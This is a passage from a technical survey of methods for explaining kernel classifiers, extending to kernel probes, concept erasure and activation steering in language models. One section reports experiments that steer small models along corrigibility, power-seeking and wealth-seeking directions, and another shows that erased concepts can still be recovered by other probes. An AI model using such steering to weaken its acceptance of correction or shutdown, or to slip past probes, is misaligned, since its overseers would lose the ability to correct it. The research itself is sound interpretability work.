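When the user can only query the classifier, the number of queries matters too. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) fits a second model to the labels seen so far and uses it to choose the next query. Guerrero and Rojas tested it on a Gaussian support vector machine with c = 1, trained on two interlocking half-moons. ACE needed 14 queries to find a counterfactual at distance 0.68. Growing Spheres, which samples random points at increasing distances, needed 501 and found one at 0.59. The ACE counterfactual is 15% farther away but changes only one of the two variables, which makes it easier to explain. This comparison covers a single input.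 The number of queries also matters less to someone who has the support vectors and coefficients, because they can evaluate f thousands of times with little computation.

The size of the smallest change that alters a picture's label determines whether a person can see the change. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, estimated this size for 388 pictures of clothing that all their models classified correctly, measuring each change by its largest alteration to any pixel. For each picture, they ran a strong gradient-based attack, which searches for a label-changing alteration within a size limit, and used bisection to find the smallest limit at which the attack succeeded.

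For most pictures, a kernel classifier required a larger change than an ordinary neural network. For the median picture, a Gaussian kernel classifier also required a larger change than two neural networks trained to resist such attacks. Each estimate is an upper limit, because an attack can miss a smaller change. Misses are a particular concern with Gaussian kernels, whose gradients can vanish or point away from the boundary, as in the two-point example. Yadav and colleagues therefore also ran attacks that use no gradients, to check that the kernel classifiers' apparent robustness was real.

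The nearest boundary point can depend on how distance is measured. In *Geometric-analytical Generation of Counterfactuals for Prototype-based Classifiers*, Kaden, Reuss and Villmann (2026) study classifiers that assign each input to the nearest of several prototypes. They argue that a counterfactual explains a model only if the distance used to find it agrees with the model's measure of dissimilarity. For a kernel classifier, the corresponding measure is the distance between the inputs' images in feature space. With a Gaussian kernel, a closer input always has a closer image, so distance in input space and distance in feature space select the same boundary point. With a polynomial kernel, they can select different points.

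### Moving along a line in feature space

The user can also make a finite change by moving the image φ(x) in a straight line through feature space, without staying on the surface of images, and computing a pre-image at each step.

Kwok and Tsang took ten clusters of handwritten digits and drew a line in feature space between each pair of cluster centers. They then used their distance method to compute pre-images at evenly spaced points along each line. The resulting sequences show one digit gradually turning into another. They judged these sequences visually better than cross-fading, which blends the two pictures pixel by pixel, but reported no numerical comparison. Their warning about pre-images outside the data also applies to the intermediate pictures.

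This experiment did not use a classifier, but the line between two centers is parallel to the normal vector w of the classifier that assigns each input to the nearer center. So each sequence shows a movement along that classifier's w.

In the two-point example, the line from φ(1) to φ(−1) is also parallel to w. The table gives the best pre-image at five points on this line for three bandwidths.

| Distance along the line | c = 0.5 | c = 2 | c = 8 |
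|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1.00 or −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | −1.00 | −0.89 | −0.60 |
| 100% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With the narrow kernel, the pre-image stays at one training input and then jumps to the other, so a user would see two examples and nothing in between. With c = 2, most of the change happens near the middle. How gradually one class seems to turn into the other therefore depends on the bandwidth as well as the data.

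For any classifier and a positive input x, the line to follow is φ(x) − t·w, with t increasing from 0. The line meets the hyperplane at t = f(x)/‖w‖², but the pre-image of that point may not lie on the boundary. For x = (2, 1) in the four-point example, the line meets the hyperplane at t = 4, where the pre-image is (1.99, 0.25) and has a score of about 0.5. The pre-image doesn't reach the boundary until t = 5, at (2, 0).

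That this is also the nearest boundary point is only partly a coincidence. Expanding the squared distance that the pre-image search minimizes gives

‖φ(z) − φ(x) + t·w‖² = ‖φ(z) − φ(x)‖² + 2t(f(z) − f(x)) + t²‖w‖²

The first term keeps z similar to x and the second favors a lower score, so this is a counterfactual search in which the score has weight 2t. If the best z has a score of exactly 0, no other boundary input has an image closer to φ(x). With a Gaussian kernel, z is then also the boundary point nearest to x in input space.

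A user can therefore increase t and compute f at each pre-image until f changes sign. If the pre-image jumps across the boundary, as it does with the narrow kernel in the table, bisection between the last two pre-images still finds a boundary point, though not necessarily the nearest one.

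## Measuring how much each input variable contributes

A counterfactual applies to only one input, but the scikit-learn user on the mailing list wanted to know how much each variable matters to the classifier overall. Several methods use the support vectors and their coefficients to compute numbers comparable to a linear classifier's weights, without reconstructing an input. They differ most in how they treat interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on the value of another.

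### Coefficients of a polynomial kernel

The polynomial that gives the equation of the boundary also gives weights. For the kernel (r + x·x′)², where r is a positive constant, it is

f(x) = xᵀAx + 2r v·x + b

where A and v are the same sums over the support vectors as before. Variable j has the linear coefficient 2rvⱼ, its square has the coefficient Aⱼⱼ, and the product xⱼxₗ has the coefficient 2Aⱼₗ. The linear terms and squares are main effects, since each involves one variable, and the products are interactions.

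Vinge and McKelvey relate these coefficients to statistical moments of the support vectors, rather than of the whole classes, in *Understanding Support Vector Machines with Polynomial Kernels*. The vector v is the weighted sum of the positive support vectors minus that of the negative ones, and A is the same difference for products of two variables. A large positive coefficient on xⱼxₗ therefore means this product tends to be higher among the positive support vectors. A cubic kernel adds products of three variables, and so on.

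The coefficients also depend on the units and the zero point of each variable. Suppose someone records x₁ in the four-point example as u₁ = x₁ + 3. The same decision function is then

x₁x₂ = u₁x₂ − 3x₂

and x₂ now has a main effect of −3. The classifier has no main effects only if we measure both variables from the center of the data, so it makes sense to center and scale the variables before training.

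The constant r also affects the relative sizes of the terms, because in a kernel of degree D, the terms of degree d contain the factor r^(D−d). With D = 10 and the same support vectors and coefficients αᵢ, doubling r makes the linear terms 512 times as large relative to the tenth-degree terms.

For the quadratic kernel, the squared length of w also splits into a quadratic and a linear part:

‖w‖² = Σⱼ Σₗ Aⱼₗ² + 2r‖v‖²

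Vinge and McKelvey give a similar formula, but it counts the interaction terms twice. For the four-point example it would give 1 instead of 1/2.

### Splitting the squared length of w

Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas (2026), in *Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels*, extend this kind of split to individual variables and to interactions of any order. Their method, ORCA, requires a particular kind of kernel. Each variable is first scaled to run from −1 to 1 and has its own kernel

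kₙ(x, x′) = p₀(x)p₀(x′) + p₁(x)p₁(x′) + … + pₙ(x)pₙ(x′)

where pₘ is a polynomial of degree m. The full kernel is the product of these kernels over all variables. The polynomials are orthonormal: under a chosen distribution on the interval, the average of pₗpₘ is 1 if l = m and 0 otherwise. For the uniform distribution they are the Legendre polynomials, which start with p₀ = 1 and p₁ = √3 x.

Feature space then has one coordinate for each way of choosing one polynomial per variable and multiplying them. If P is such a product, the corresponding coordinate of w is

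c_P = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ P(xᵢ)

and ‖w‖² is the sum of all the c_P². To find a variable's share of ‖w‖², ORCA adds up the squares for every product that involves the variable and divides by ‖w‖². It does the same for products that involve only that variable, for each pair of variables, for each number of interacting variables and for each total degree.

Because the polynomials are orthonormal, the variables' contributions are also shares of the variance that the score would have if the variables were independent and followed the chosen distribution. Real data may leave much of the input box empty, so part of a variable's share can come from the classifier's behavior where there are no data.

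Soto-Larrosa and colleagues tested ORCA on four artificial problems with two variables and 1,200 training points each. They used the same Legendre kernel with n = 2 throughout.

| Quantity that determines the label | Share of single-variable terms | Share of pair terms | Support vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 0.8x₂ | 81.4% | 18.6% | 76 |
| Quadratic in x₁ plus a multiple of x₂ | 99.5% | 0.5% | 124 |
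| x₁ + x₂ + √3 x₁x₂ | 73.7% | 26.3% | 95 |
| x₁x₂ | 0.2% | 99.8% | 185 |

All four classifiers had a test accuracy of 90%, but only because Soto-Larrosa and colleagues selected and labeled the test points to produce that figure. The experiment shows that accuracy alone can't reveal a classifier's structure, but not how often equally accurate classifiers differ in practice. ORCA describes the trained classifier, which may differ from the process that generated the data. In the first row, for example, the classifier has a sizable interaction although the rule behind the labels has none.

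A second experiment compared five families of polynomials on the same data, two interlocking spirals. Test accuracy was 97% for four families and 99% for the fifth, while the share of pair terms ranged from 70% to 87%. Part of this range may come from the way each kernel measures length. For example, the same function, x₁ + x₁x₂, has a 25% share of pair terms with Legendre polynomials and 33% with Chebyshev polynomials.

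ORCA's shares on real data need to be compared with a baseline. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues trained a classifier on six measurements of the pelvis and spine to separate 210 patients with spinal disorders from 100 without. It reached 83.5% accuracy on test patients, compared with 68.0% for always predicting a disorder. Interactions of three or more variables made up 80% of ‖w‖². But about 90% of the available terms are such interactions, so their share is smaller than it would be if ‖w‖² were spread evenly over all terms.

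The grade of spondylolisthesis, a slipped vertebra, was involved in 90% of ‖w‖², compared with 46% to 61% for the other measurements. An even spread would give each variable 67%. The 90% share is plausible because 150 of the 210 patients with a disorder had spondylolisthesis. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues leave to future work whether the shares are stable across different training samples.

For d variables, there are (n + 1)ᵈ terms. With n = 2, this is 729 for six variables and about 3.5 billion for twenty, so listing them all is practical only when there are few variables.

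### Rewriting the fit as a linear model

Groenen and Greenacre (2025), in *Interpretable Kernels*, look for one weight per variable instead. Let X be the matrix with one training input per row and K the kernel matrix. Their method replaces K with the closest matrix of the form XAXᵀ, which is

K̂ = PKP, where P = X(XᵀX)⁻Xᵀ

Here (XᵀX)⁻ is the inverse of XᵀX, or a generalized inverse if XᵀX is not invertible. Training with K̂ gives scores of the form Xγ, where γ contains one weight per variable. Groenen and Greenacre measure how well K̂ replaces K by the "kernel accounted for", ‖K̂‖²/‖K‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries.

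If there are at least as many variables as training inputs, and the inputs are linearly independent, K̂ equals K and the linear model reproduces the kernel model's training scores exactly. Under these conditions, some linear function can match any list of scores on the training inputs, so the exact match does not mean that the kernel model is linear. Groenen and Greenacre point out that the two models can still disagree on new inputs.

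They tested this case by predicting the sugar content of apples from 255 variables derived from light measurements, with 119 apples for training. The two models had the same training error. Across 100 random splits of the data, the kernel model had the lower test error more often.

The other test had more observations than variables. It used the proportions of 48 groups of bacteria in 975 samples to predict whether a person had Crohn's disease. The table gives the median error rates over 100 random splits.

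| Model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel | 2.9% | 16.3% |
| Linear version of the kernel model | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 16.9% | 20.6% |

The linear version accounted for 75% of the kernel but kept only about a seventh of the kernel model's advantage over logistic regression on test data. Its weights were also a shrunken version of the logistic regression's, so they are a poor guide to what made the Gaussian kernel more accurate.

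### Averaging the squared slope

A sensitivity map works with any differentiable kernel and does not assume that f is linear. It starts from the gradient of f at a single input and averages the squared slope for each variable over n data points:

sⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ (∂f/∂xⱼ at xᵢ)²

Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from canceling. If we also average the products of slopes for different variables, we get a matrix called the average gradient outer product, with the sensitivity map on its diagonal.

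In *Visualization of nonlinear kernel models in neuroimaging by sensitivity maps*, Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2010) applied this technique to kernel classifiers of brain scans, using the logarithm of the predicted class probability in place of f. They first simulated images in which the label was the product of the activity in two regions, as in the four-point example, and two other regions were irrelevant. A linear classifier was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while a nonlinear support vector machine was right 90% of the time.

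They then trained three kinds of kernel classifier to tell from brain scans whether people were tapping with the left or the right hand. They tested the reproducibility of each classifier's maps by measuring how similar the maps were when the classifier was trained on different people. The support vector machine had an accuracy of 99.1% and a map reproducibility of 0.86. A relevance vector machine, which kept only three training inputs on average, was nearly as accurate at 98.0%, but its map reproducibility was 0.44, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee a stable map.

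Sensitivity maps do not show whether raising a variable favors one class or the other. To show this, Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues, in *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging*, group the inputs of a class by both position and gradient, then average the signed slopes within each group. In one test designed to require this grouping, people saw a flickering checkerboard on the left, the right, both sides or neither, and the classifier had to separate "both" and "neither" from "left" and "right". The class favored by more activity on one side of the brain then depends on activity on the other side, so positive and negative slopes could cancel out in a single average.

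With a narrow Gaussian kernel, the slopes at the training inputs can be misleadingly small. In the two-point example with c = 0.5, the slope is 0.003 at both training inputs and 1.08 on the boundary. A sensitivity map computed at the training inputs would be almost zero, even though the only input variable determines the label. The map is more useful for comparing variables within a classifier than for comparing classifiers with different bandwidths.

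### Shapley values for a single prediction

The Shapley values that ShapDBM uses to arrange its maps can also explain a single score. To compute them, a user adds the variables one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the score when variable j joins. If v(S) is the score with only the variables in the set S present, and there are d variables, the Shapley value of variable j is

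Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d!] · [v(S with j) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain j. There are 2ᵈ⁻¹ such sets, so general-purpose software such as SHAP usually samples them.

Mastropietro, Feldmann and Bajorath (2023), in *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models*, developed a shortcut for computing exact Shapley values with Gaussian kernels when the variables are yes-or-no, such as whether a molecule contains a certain substructure. The kernel value then depends only on how many features differ between the two molecules being compared, so the method can count sets of features instead of listing them.

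They tested it on a classifier that used 5,487 features to identify, with 93% accuracy, molecules that bind to a particular receptor. The median correlation between the exact values and SHAP's was only 0.12, which they attribute to SHAP's approximation. But the two methods also treat missing features differently. SHAP fills them in from other molecules, while the exact method leaves them out of the kernel, so the results could disagree even if SHAP sampled every set of features.

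Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, extend the shortcut to continuous variables. A Gaussian kernel is a product of one factor per variable, kᵢⱼ = exp(−(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²/c), and their method removes a variable by setting its factor to 1. The Shapley value of variable j is then

Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ (kᵢⱼ − 1) ∫₀¹ Πₗ (1 − t + t·kᵢₗ) dt

where the product runs over all variables except j. (This integral is equivalent to the sum that Mohammadi and colleagues use.) Their algorithm takes time proportional to the number of support vectors and the square of the number of variables. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) uses numerical integration and is faster still. For text classifiers with 5,000 variables, it explained each text in 1.5 to 24 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the earlier algorithm did not finish any of 100 texts within 300 seconds.

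These contributions are exact only for the chosen definition of a missing variable. Setting a variable's factor to 1 treats the input as matching every support vector on that variable at once, which is generally impossible. The contributions also depend on the kernel's value when no features are present. Mastropietro and colleagues set this value to 0, and all the credit for a feature that two molecules share comes from that choice. Under the definition of Mohammadi and colleagues, a shared feature gets no credit.

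### Relevance propagation

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, deal with the fading slopes of Gaussian classifiers by rewriting the classifier as a small neural network. The network has three layers:

1. For each pair of a positive support vector xᵢ and a negative one xⱼ, compute zᵢⱼ = ‖x − xⱼ‖² − ‖x − xᵢ‖² + c ln(αᵢ/αⱼ). The squares of x cancel, so zᵢⱼ is linear in x.
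2. For each negative support vector, take a smooth maximum of zᵢⱼ over the positive ones.
3. Take a smooth minimum of the results over the negative support vectors.

When b = 0, the output simplifies to

g(x) = c ln[S₊(x)/S₋(x)]

where S₊ and S₋ are the sums of αᵢk(x, xᵢ) over the positive and negative support vectors. Since f = S₊ − S₋, g and f always have the same sign. In the two-point example, g(x) = 4x for every bandwidth, so its slope never fades.

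The method then passes the output back through the network. The relevance of variable l is

Rₗ = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢpⱼ · 2(xᵢₗ − xⱼₗ)(xₗ − η·mᵢⱼₗ)

where mᵢⱼ is the midpoint between the two support vectors. The weights pᵢ and pⱼ sum to 1 within each class and are larger for support vectors close to x. The setting η, between 0 and 1, moves the reference point from the origin toward the midpoint. The whole calculation costs about as much as evaluating the classifier twice.

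To test the explanations, Bley and colleagues removed variables from each input in order of relevance and recorded how soon the label changed. Their method ranked first on six of eleven data sets and second on two. Its advantage was largest with narrow kernels, where fading slopes are most common. SHAP might have done better with more computation, since the test used only ten random orders per input. Squared gradients came last on nine data sets. They have no sign, so they can't separate variables that support the label from those that oppose it. This makes them a poor choice for explaining one prediction, but it is weaker evidence against averaging them over many inputs.

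Plotting relevance values against a second variable can also reveal interactions. In a classifier of white wine quality, Bley and colleagues found that a moderate amount of sugar raised the score most when the wine was low in chloride, while more sugar steadily lowered the score in high-chloride wines.

### Comparing the methods on the four-point example

The table shows the results of applying each method to the four-point data. The Shapley and relevance values were computed with a Gaussian kernel with c = 2, which gives the same decision boundary.

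| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial coefficients | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ORCA, shares of ‖w‖² | 0% alone | 0% alone | 100% |
| *Interpretable Kernels*, weights | 0 | 0 | Not measured |
| Average signed slope | 0 | 0 | Not measured |
| Sensitivity map | 1 | 1 | Not measured |
| Shapley values at (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | Not measured |
| Shapley values at (2, 1) | 0.34 | 0.34 | Not measured |
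| Relevance at (1, 1) | 1.93 | 1.93 | Not measured |
| Relevance at (2, 1) | 0.93 | 3.51 | Not measured |

Any linear summary must be zero here, because reversing both variables leaves every label unchanged. The share of the kernel accounted for is 38%, or 67% after centering, but it does not reveal this problem because it is calculated from K and the inputs, without the labels. A user could therefore find that a linear model accounts for two thirds of the kernel even though it explains none of the classification.

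The sensitivity map and the Shapley values show that both variables matter, but not that each matters only in combination with the other. If the baseline were the mean input, the linear score (x₁ + x₂)/2 would also give each variable a Shapley value of 0.5 at (1, 1).

At (2, 1), Shapley values divide the score equally between x₁ and x₂, while relevance propagation gives most of the credit to x₂. The boundary is twice as far away along x₁ as along x₂, so relevance propagation is closer to what a user would learn from a counterfactual. Shapley values better reflect that the score requires both variables.

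### When to use weights instead of a reconstructed input

Weights are usually more informative than a pre-image when each variable has its own meaning, as in a table of blood measurements. A reconstructed patient would have a value for every measurement, with nothing to show which ones the classifier ignores. Weights can also describe interactions that no single input point can represent. In the four-point example, one input point captures less than half of ‖w‖², while a single interaction coefficient describes the classifier completely.

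For handwritten digits, a reconstructed input is often easier to understand than a list of weights. A single pixel means little, and a quadratic kernel on 16 × 16 pictures has 32,640 interactions between pairs of pixels. Weights are also hard to interpret when variables are strongly correlated, because many different sets of weights can give nearly the same predictions. A variable may even have a large weight only because it cancels noise in another. Strings and graphs of varying size may have no fixed list of variables to weight.

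Brain scans are an intermediate case. Once the scans are aligned, each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, covers roughly the same place in every brain, so a map of the weights can be read as a picture. It shows which locations the classifier is sensitive to, but not what a typical scan from either class looks like.

Weights can also help with the other methods, such as drawing a slice of the boundary. A user with dozens of variables has to choose two for the axes, and the pair with the largest interaction is a good place to start.

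## Mapping kernel boundaries back into a language model's activations

A single activation in a language model usually has no known meaning, unlike a voxel in an aligned brain scan, which has a known location. A list of weights on individual activations therefore explains little, and nobody can judge a reconstructed activation vector by eye. But a researcher can put the vector back into the network and observe how the output changes.

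A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one activation vector per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. To study a concept such as refusal, researchers collect activations from prompts with and without the concept and train a probe, a classifier that tells the two groups apart. If the probe is a kernel classifier, its input space is the space of activations, and a pre-image is an activation vector.

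### Erasing a concept in feature space

Removing a concept from a network's vectors can reduce bias or test whether someone has located the concept. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to remove gender. Their main experiment used vectors from GloVe, an older collection with one fixed vector per word, for the 15,000 words most strongly associated with men or women.

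1. Approximate the kernel's feature space with 1,024 coordinates.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from these coordinates, while training a projection P to remove the one direction that hurts the classifier most.
3. Train a small neural network g to turn each word vector x into a new vector whose image is close to Pφ(x).

The network in the last step minimizes

‖Pφ(x) − φ(g(x))‖² + ‖(I − P)φ(g(x))‖²

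where the second term penalizes anything that remains of the removed direction.

The erasure worked in feature space, where a linear classifier predicted gender correctly 50.59% of the time, compared with 50.58% for always guessing the more common class. The network g's average error was also small, at 1.8% of its targets' squared length. But when Ravfogel and colleagues trained new classifiers on the resulting word vectors, using the same kernel as for the erasure, some recovered gender.

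| Kernel used for erasure and recovery | Accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|
| Linear | 54% |
| Quadratic | 49–56% |
| Cubic | 49–93% |
| Gaussian, c = 10 | 49% |
| Gaussian, c = 6.7 | 68% |
| Gaussian, c = 5 | 89% |

Since the concept was gone in feature space, it must have returned when the features were mapped back to word vectors. The 1,024-coordinate approximation may be part of the cause, because the new classifiers used the exact kernel. But the pre-image step can restore a concept even without approximation.

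In the four-point example, removing w from the image of (1, 1) sets the product coordinate to 0 and leaves (1, 1, 0, 1, √2, √2). After the same change to all four images, no linear classifier in feature space can separate the classes. But no input has the edited image of (1, 1), because x₁ = x₂ = 1 forces the product coordinate to be √2. The input that minimizes the loss above is (0.69, 0.69), which still has a score of 0.48. The other three points also move straight toward the origin, and the four form a smaller square that the same kernel separates perfectly.

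The 1.8% error is also larger than it sounds, because the images share a large common component. With c = 10, two word vectors of length 1 at right angles have similarity 0.82. For such vectors, 1.8% of an image's squared length is about a tenth of its squared distance from the average image, which is easily enough to contain the information that separates two classes.

Classifiers of a different type recovered gender almost completely. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel Ravfogel and colleagues had used for the erasure, and a polynomial kernel with different settings reached 98%. A better pre-image would probably not have prevented this, because removing one direction in one feature space leaves other traces of gender in place. The linear kernel has an exact pre-image, and the neural network still reached 97% after erasure with that kernel.

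The erasure did little damage to other information. The correlation between word-vector similarity and human judgments of similarity fell from 0.400 to 0.387 at worst. In a separate test on vectors from BERT, an early language model, accuracy at predicting people's professions from short biographies fell from 76.9% to 74.2%. These tests don't show how a network would process the altered vectors, because no one fed them back into one.

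### Steering along a curved path

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, so that the output shows more or less of some trait. Linear steering adds the same vector to every activation, often the difference between the average activations of the two classes. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) replaces this fixed vector with a change that depends on the activation.

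They run kernel PCA on activations from both classes, with a quadratic or cubic kernel and 20 components. In these 20 coordinates, they take the unit vector u that points from the average of one class to the average of the other. For each new token with activation a and coordinates t, the steered activation is

a + g(t + αu) − g(t)

where g is a pre-image map and α sets the strength. The original activation a is in the formula because 20 components can't reproduce it. Whatever g(t) misses stays unchanged.

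Any curvature in the path must come from g. With N'konzi and Klus's decoder, g is linear apart from a constant, so every activation would change by the same vector and the method would reduce to linear steering. Raval and colleagues found that the size and direction of the change varied between activations, so their map curved the path.

It is unclear which map that was. The main text of *Curveball Steering* describes a weighted average of training activations, with more weight on those whose coordinates are close to the target. According to the appendix, averaging was used for artificial data and kernel ridge regression for real activations, but the appendix also calls averaging "more stable for our steering application". One likely reason is that an average can't leave the range of the training activations, whereas a regression can extrapolate well beyond it. At very large α, almost all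 the weight in the average falls on the training activation farthest along u, and raising α further changes nothing.

The experiments used two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The first four rows of the table give the largest rise, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behavior in a two-choice question. The other rows give the rise in a score out of 100 that another language model assigned to free-form answers. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction or shutdown.

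| Concept | Phi, linear | Phi, curved | Llama, linear | Llama, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigible | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humor | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |

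Curved steering had a larger effect than linear steering in seven of eight comparisons on two-choice questions, but in only three of eight on free-form answers, which are closer to how people use these models. Its largest advantage, on corrigibility in Phi, is hard to interpret because linear steering may have suited the two-choice questions badly. Linear steering moved Phi by less than 3 points on every two-choice behavior but by 61 points or more on every trait.

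Raval and colleagues justify the curved path by measuring the geometry of the activations. They trained neural networks to compress activations into a few coordinates. For pairs of points, they then divided the length of the shortest path, measured through the decoder, by the straight-line distance between the points' compressed coordinates. Many of the ratios were far above 1, which they take as evidence against a linear geometry. But the ratio also depends on the scale of the compressed coordinates. A linear decoder that doubles all lengths would give a ratio of 2 everywhere without any curvature.

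The finding that different clusters of activations have different average steering directions is better evidence, and it fits the idea that one fixed vector is a compromise. Avoiding that compromise makes steering slower, because each new token must be compared with every training activation, up to about 2,000.

### Reducing a kernel classifier to a few directions

A cheaper approach is to summarize the kernel classifier with a few fixed directions. The gradient of f is already a vector in input space, so this requires no pre-image. The average gradient outer product, whose diagonal is the sensitivity map, is

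M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

with each gradient written as a column. For any direction u of length 1, uᵀMu is the average squared slope of f along u. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction in which the score changes most, on average over the data. For a linear classifier, M = wwᵀ and this eigenvector is w, up to its length and sign. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the two side by side as steering vectors: the normal to the boundary for logistic regression, and the top eigenvector of M for a kernel model.

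*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) also feeds M back into the training. The resulting algorithm, a recursive feature machine (RFM), repeats two steps:

1. Fit a kernel model in which the distance between x and x′ is √((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)), starting with M equal to the identity matrix.
2. Compute a new M from the gradients of the fitted model.

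Directions that hardly affect the score then count less and less in the distance. For linear models, *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) shows that later rounds keep the same relevant directions and change only their weights.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, applied RFMs to language models. They trained one at each layer, with as few as 64 labeled prompts, and added a multiple of its top eigenvector to the activations. These vectors made models answer in Shakespearean English or Mandarin, or rewrite Python programs in JavaScript. RFM vectors received the best ratings overall on the programming task, but vectors from linear methods did about as well on translation between human languages.

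Most of the later improvement came from the training data. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested 512 concepts, including fears, moods and expert personas, on Llama-3.1-8B. To activate a concept, they put an instruction in front of 200 of 400 prompts. Using an RFM each time, they could steer 27% to 61% of the concepts, depending on which of four tokens at the end of the prompt they took the activations from.

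Choosing the token separately at each layer, based on its attention to the added instruction, raised the share to 78%. Attention determines how much one token draws on another. Replacing yes-or-no labels with graded ones based on the amount of attention raised the share above 90%, and the full method reached about 95%. Graded labels also improved linear regression, though RFMs remained the best overall.

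Reducing a kernel classifier to its top eigenvector can lose what made the kernel useful. In the four-point example, the gradients are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and M is the identity matrix, so every direction is a top eigenvector. But some directions are better for steering than others. Adding (2, 2) to any of the four points gives a positive input, while adding (2, 0) leaves (1, −1) negative. The matrix A from the polynomial expansion distinguishes between directions, because its eigenvalue is positive along (1, 1) and negative along (1, −1).

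Even when the boundary is straight, moving an input along the direction that best separates two classes may not turn it into a typical member of the other class. Suppose each negative input (0, t), with t from 0 to 10, has a positive counterpart (1, t + 5). The maximum-margin boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0.5, so w points along (1, 0), but the step from an input to its counterpart is (1, 5). Beaglehole and colleagues illustrate the same point with two ellipses and call the connection between detection and steering an open question.

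### Curved boundaries compared with linear probes

*Aggregate and conquer* tests RFMs and linear probes on the same activations, so their results can be compared directly. The table gives results for the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The F1 score combines the share of true cases a probe finds with the share of cases it flags that are true, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | RFM | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
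|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.927 |
| The same directions, on general queries | 0.669 | 0.617 | 0.244 |
| Hallucinations in longer text (FAVA) | 0.614 | 0.603 | 0.235 |
| Queries likely to cause hallucinations | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.658 |
| Harmful requests to agents | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.564 |
| Toxic chats | 0.566 | 0.648 | 0.609 |
| Untruthful statements | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.872 |

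The RFM outperforms a linear probe on four tasks and does worse on three. When Beaglehole and colleagues combined directions from all layers with a linear regression, RFM directions did slightly better than linear ones on five tasks, equally well on one and worse on toxic chats. They interpret their results as support for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space.

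In the erasure experiment, a linear classifier initially identified gender with over 99% accuracy, so a curved boundary could add almost nothing to detection. After the linear direction was removed, nonlinear classifiers still identified gender easily. A linear probe can therefore be enough to detect a concept but not to show that it has been removed.

A kernel's extra flexibility is also hard to use with few examples. A linear probe can usually fit the training labels of 400 activations perfectly when each has 4,096 coordinates, so only accuracy on new prompts can show that a curved boundary is necessary.

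In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward one of four tasks, depending on the vector's length. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer toward their own task but steer toward an unrelated one when added together. Hewitt grants that linear probes and steering often work well, but the experiments show that later layers respond to a direction in a highly nonlinear way. A linear or kernel probe can miss this because it only classifies the activations it receives.

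### Activations the network would not normally produce

A large steering step can produce an activation unlike any the network computes from real text. If the output then goes wrong, it is hard to tell why. Beaglehole and colleagues steered a model toward the football player Cam Newton with a vector from linear regression, and it answered that Newton had invented the first baseball in 1876. They conclude that the vector was less specific than the RFM's, but an unusual activation could also have produced this answer.

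Raval and colleagues studied the problem with artificial data. They placed two classes on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions and measured how far each steered point ended up from its nearest training points. On strongly curved spheres, curved steering stayed about three times as close to the training points as linear steering did. On nearly flat ones, the two performed similarly. The comparison favors the curved method because its pre-images here were averages of training points. The more curved spheres were also smaller, while the range of steering strengths stayed the same, so a straight step of a given length overshot them by more. No network processed the points, so the test can't show how much distance from the data affects a model's output.

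Averaging doesn't guarantee a normal activation either. For example, the midpoint between two points on a sphere lies inside it. The part of the original activation that the method adds back may also never occur together with the new part.

The kernel classifier's score is a poor way to detect that steering has moved an activation far from the training data. With a Gaussian kernel, or the Laplace kernel that RFMs use here, the score approaches a constant far from that data, as it does at x = 5 in the two-point example. The probe that supplied the steering direction can therefore give a strongly steered activation an inconclusive score, whatever text the model then generates. A more direct check is to compare the activation's distance to its nearest training activations with the same distance for activations from new, unsteered prompts.

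## Checking what a reconstructed input shows about the model

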